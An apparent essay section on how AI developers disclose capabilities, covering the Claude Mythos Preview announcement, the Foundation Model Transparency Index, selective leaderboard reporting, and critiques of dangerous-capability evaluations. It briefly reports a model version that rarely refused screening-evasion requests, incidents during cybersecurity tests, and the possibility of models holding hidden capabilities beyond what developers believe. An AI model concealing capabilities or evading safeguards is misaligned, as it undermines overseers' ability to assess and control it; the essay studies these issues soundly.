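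### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not plan to put on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

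Anthropic gave different readers different amounts of detail. The public got benchmark scores, technical accounts of some flaws that had already been fixed, and a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was Anthropic's first card for a model it was not selling. For many of the unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals nothing now but will later let anyone confirm that Anthropic has not altered its account. Eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software could use the model itself for defensive work. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in an interview that the company had also briefed the Trump administration (Çelebi, 2026).

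The combined rule may partly explain why Anthropic published so much about a model that few people could buy. Most forecasts of AI progress had been too low, so customers and investors probably underrated whatever Anthropic had not yet announced. In the market where buyers matter more, if the model was at 95 and everyone assumed 60, a report would have been worth 15 after subtracting its cost.

Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) described "a layer of dread" among policymakers at that month's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who had far more questions than answers. An announcement like this can also change what regulators assume about developers that have published nothing. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* discusses White House plans for safety evaluations of frontier models in general.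 If officials raise their estimates of what every silent developer's models can do, rivals with weaker models have more reason to report what theirs can do.

In June, Anthropic released two models of the same class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that within days the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, and that it shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), citing a source at Anthropic, reports that officials had first given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat to national security.

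Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, presents this as the company's own warnings being used against it. Those warnings may have contributed, but the order concerned models on general release, which officials could have worried about without reading any report. The government was also already in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, as Fortune (2026) reported in April. The episode shows that officials can impose a heavy burden on a model they consider dangerous, but it gives little evidence of how much of that burden comes from publishing a capability report.

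The effect on rivals is even harder to determine. A week after the April announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme it had been running since February to give cyber defenders access to its models. Haotian Ding notes that one cannot tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The episode is also not a clean test of the model, because Anthropic published benchmark results, so rivals did not have to guess at its progress from the warning alone. Google, which develops competing models, was also one of the partners with access.

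Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. But Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, and Fortune found that even some of Anthropic's sharpest critics thought the model might be a real advance.

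Anthropic's defenders usually argue that withholding a valuable product costs too much to be a publicity stunt. *Against credulous AI hype* replies that the model may not have been ready, and that Anthropic had a stock market listing to prepare for. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written after the June release, Marcus summed up the routine as "scare, hype, release" and compared the episode with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back an early model called GPT-2, which involved some of the same people.

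In June, The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive had denied that his warnings about jobs were a marketing stunt. He gave a stronger reply in October. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports his statement that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but kept them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. Rivals do seem to have been able to close that lead, since Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. But outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic could have sold in the spring, when it may have lacked the computing power as well as the safeguards.

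The warning could easily have been both true and good marketing, but in Haotian Ding's model the marketing would still matter for safety. If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will pay for the warning and risk its lead only if the warning makes an accident less likely overall. This no longer holds if the warning also wins customers or investors, because the laboratory may then issue it even when the resulting precautions reduce the risk by less than a rival adds by speeding up.

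## What AI developers disclose in practice

Developers' own publications are a rough test of these theories. If buyers reward capability and distrust silence, developers should publish nearly all their scores. Developers should say less about their models' dangers if regulators place burdens on more capable models, at least while officials underestimate what those models can do. The record fits both predictions fairly well, but it often also fits more ordinary explanations, such as cost, secrecy, company culture and law.

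### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest record of AI developers' disclosures is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their leading model. Of the indicators, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two scorers judged each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

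The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but much of that fall reflects changes in the index. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were also scored for the first time and averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, only five or six points lower than before. Meta (60 to 31), Mistral (55 to 18) and OpenAI (49 to 35) fell sharply, while IBM and Writer improved a lot.

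Some of the remaining fall reflects less cooperation. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the researchers had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025, and outsiders miss things that a company could tell them. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. In 2025, OpenAI also stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. No newer edition seems to have appeared, so the latest scores describe models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

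Transparency scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for Midjourney and xAI to 95 for IBM. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its models, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. A pressure that affected every company equally could not explain such a wide range.

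But companies face different pressures depending on their customers. The four that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mostly serve consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. Business customers are probably closer to the sophisticated buyer than consumers are.

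Secrecy explains the same pattern about as well. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, may have fewer technical secrets that rivals want. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, but it scored only 39. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers whose five members in the index averaged 38. Thirteen companies are too few to separate the effect of a company's customers from the effect of its secrets.

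### Scores without methods

Most of the index covers topics other than capability reports, such as training data and energy use. The index found a large gap between evaluations of what a model can do and evaluations of the harm it might cause.

| What companies disclosed | Capability evaluations | Risk evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Results, when the model came out | 12 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 2 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

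No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model had been trained on some of the answers.

If buyers reward capability and regulators burden it, one would expect this gap between the two kinds of results. Wan and colleagues similarly explain that good scores sell products, while findings about risk may lead to lawsuits. Cost could also explain the gap, because almost any developer can run a public mathematics benchmark, but testing whether a model helps people make weapons takes specialists.

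Developers often publish scores without fully describing how they ran the tests. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length or the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6%.

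Habit probably explains most of the omissions, because the outsiders had no model to sell and still left out more than 80% of the settings. Cost is a poor explanation, since printing a setting costs about as little as printing the fat content of a salad dressing. A developer does lose nothing by leaving out its methods if readers draw no conclusion from the omission, just as it loses nothing by leaving out scores if buyers are naive.

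Scores are harder to verify when settings are missing, and few people try to verify them. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. A developer that publishes a flattering score is therefore unlikely to be contradicted. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

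The desire to protect trade secrets better explains why companies withhold details of how they build their models. Anthropic's entries in the index cite competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that publishing how much computing power it used, together with other details, could help rivals work out its methods. These reasons would apply even if everyone judged the models' capabilities accurately.

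### Choosing which scores to publish

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking site, shows people two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a small group of companies test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of the votes between them.

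A company might gain by finding a version that voters prefer, but part of the gain is luck. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions will, on average, score about 15 points too high. When researchers submitted several versions of models to the real site, they found that a company could gain an advantage even when its versions were identical or nearly so.

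A company that tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score behaves much like Milgrom's salesman, who shows only his most favourable facts. A sophisticated reader who knew that a company had tried ten versions could discount its score, but the site had not disclosed its policy on this, so even careful readers could not tell how much to subtract. Companies may not intend to exploit readers, since they routinely try several versions of a product and release the best. Whatever the motive, selective reporting can itself cause overestimation, so researchers who found the two together would still have to work out which came first.

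Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, propose private benchmarks as a remedy for a related problem, in which developers train their models for the tests they know about. They prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot give a developer a reason to improve at anything else. Suppose the evaluator instead draws a task at random after the developer has chosen its model. The developer then does best by improving at everything it thinks might come up. Compared with the best possible model for society, the loss is at most

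4B × D

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's guesses about the test depart from what people actually need.

This protection weakens as developers see more of the tasks. In the researchers' model, if the developer has seen m of N tasks, the limit on the loss becomes 4Bm/(m + N). The loss can never exceed B, so this limit is useful only while m is less than a third of N. If there are 1,000 tasks and the evaluator uses 20 a week, that covers the first 16 weeks. Using 5 a week would expose the tasks a quarter as fast but roughly double the random error in the scores. Truong and colleagues find that evaluators can restore the incentive if they keep adding new kinds of tasks.

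Keeping test tasks private would not by itself stop companies from reporting selectively. Developers could not know in advance what voters would ask on Chatbot Arena, but some developers could still choose which score to submit. To prevent this, an evaluator would also have to publish every result, or at least the number of versions each company had tried.

### Whether danger evaluations support their conclusions

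Reporting the best score helps a developer attract buyers, but a low score is more useful when it tells regulators that its model is safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined evaluations of dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and concluded that the companies usually failed to explain why their results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI judged that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with biological threats but had not reached that point, and it did not say what result would have changed that judgment.

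Stein-Perlman also criticised the companies' elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then about 0.72 after it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of another test, Anthropic got 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 for METR, though Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman deliberately chose bad cases, and noted that there was too little public information for a systematic comparison.

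In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a 28-item standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the three reports fully described how testers elicited the model's capabilities or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusions. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so the average report probably disclosed less.

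Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Readers of Google DeepMind's report could see that the model had improved, but not that it performed at the level of an expert.

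Weak elicitation and missing comparisons make a model look safer, which helps a developer if regulators accept low scores without question. But thorough elicitation takes a lot of time and resources, and Reed and colleagues note that developers sometimes test under severe time pressure before a release. Some of the flaws look innocent. For example, OpenAI used an easier version of a virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The test's creators published their recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.

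System cards from late 2026 address part of this criticism. Stein-Perlman had complained that Anthropic did not say which tests its conclusions depended on. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations it used to judge whether a model had crossed a danger threshold from those it included only for information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case about misaligned models as eight numbered claims. It also lists limitations, including the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

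Outside testing has also become more demanding in at least one case. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, describes tests on several versions of the model. One version had no biological safeguards, so refusals could not hide what it could do. SecureBio received access three weeks before the launch and found that an early version without its external filters rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

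More importantly, developers now admit to dangerous capabilities more often. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. A developer that concedes a dangerous capability no longer has to prove that its model lacks it, and must instead argue that its safeguards work. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

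People still disagree about what the results mean. In a review of the card for Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz titled one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Better reporting would not settle every such dispute. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers, found that models quickly reach the top scores on public biology benchmarks, and that it is unclear what those scores imply about real danger. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would extend reporting standards to claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Scoring the newest cards against the 28 items that Reed and colleagues used would be an easy way to measure how much reporting has improved since 2025.

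### Missing reports and advertised dangers

Developers publish some reports late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI, Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

A large upward bias explains Google's delay better than unravelling does, because Google had one of the best models of the time. A late report also lets a developer sell to optimistic customers first. But Google may just have finished the model before the report was ready. Meta's silence could reflect a change in company culture, as its disclosures declined across all three parts of the index. Reporting laws have since made it riskier for a leading developer to publish nothing.

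Developers sometimes draw attention to dangerous abilities instead. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, next to the model's results in mathematics and computer use. If customers value this ability and underrate the model, publishing the score benefits OpenAI. Anthropic may have benefited in the same way when it announced Mythos Preview.

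Legal caution is a good alternative explanation for why developers include findings of danger in system cards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says many things need to be in the card "in case something goes wrong". Legal caution does not explain why a company would put a perfect score for cyberattacks on a page meant to attract customers. That looks more like marketing, though advertising the score would be profitable even if customers' beliefs about AI capabilities were accurate on average.

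### How to isolate the effect of audience bias

None of this research isolates the effect of audience bias on AI disclosure. The index and the audits record what companies published, but not what buyers or regulators would have believed if a company had published nothing. They also usually don't show whether a company withheld a result or never ran the test. A better study would measure what the audience believes when a company publishes nothing and record which tests the company ran. It would also change the audience's beliefs without changing costs, secrecy or the law.

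A marketplace for AI agents could run such an experiment. An outside evaluator would test every agent on sale and send each score privately to the agent's developer, who could publish it for free. Buyers would know that every developer had a score. The marketplace would randomly assign each agent one of three notices, which would appear on the agent's page until its developer published the score.

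| Notice shown to buyers | Mistake it should correct |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| The average score of all agents on the marketplace | A shared bias about agents in general |
| The average score of agents whose developers have not published | That bias, and naivety about silence |

Developers would know which notice they had before deciding whether to publish. The marketplace average should lead more developers to publish if buyers overrate agents in general, and fewer if buyers underrate them. Any further increase in publishing under the third notice would suggest that buyers had inferred too little from developers' silence.

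In the simple market with one seller and free reports, 40% of developers stay silent when buyers add 20 points, and 20% do when buyers add 10. The experiment would need about 80 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The researchers could also offer refunds on a random half of the agents to test whether developers publish more when disappointed customers cost them money. To test the regulatory case, an agency could randomly vary the capability it presumes when developers apply for lighter inspection.

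Small developers on a marketplace may not behave like OpenAI or Anthropic, and there are too few leading developers for an experiment of this kind. Researchers could instead compare what one company discloses about different abilities of its models. Before each release, they would ask buyers and officials what score each would assume for an ability if the company published none. They would then check whether the company published fewer results for the abilities that these buyers and officials overrated.

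A recent survey could supply part of the questionnaire. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) asks people to imagine choosing a model for a chatbot and to rank the kinds of information they would value, including reports that compare models' accuracy, fairness and safety. Researchers would need to add a question about what people assume when such a report is missing.

Researchers would also need to see the results that companies withheld. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information to verify developers' claims, which would also let them see which tests a company had run but not reported. Comparing abilities within one company would hold its culture constant, but would not remove differences in cost or secrecy, because a test of hacking skill may cost far more than a mathematics benchmark and give rivals more useful information.
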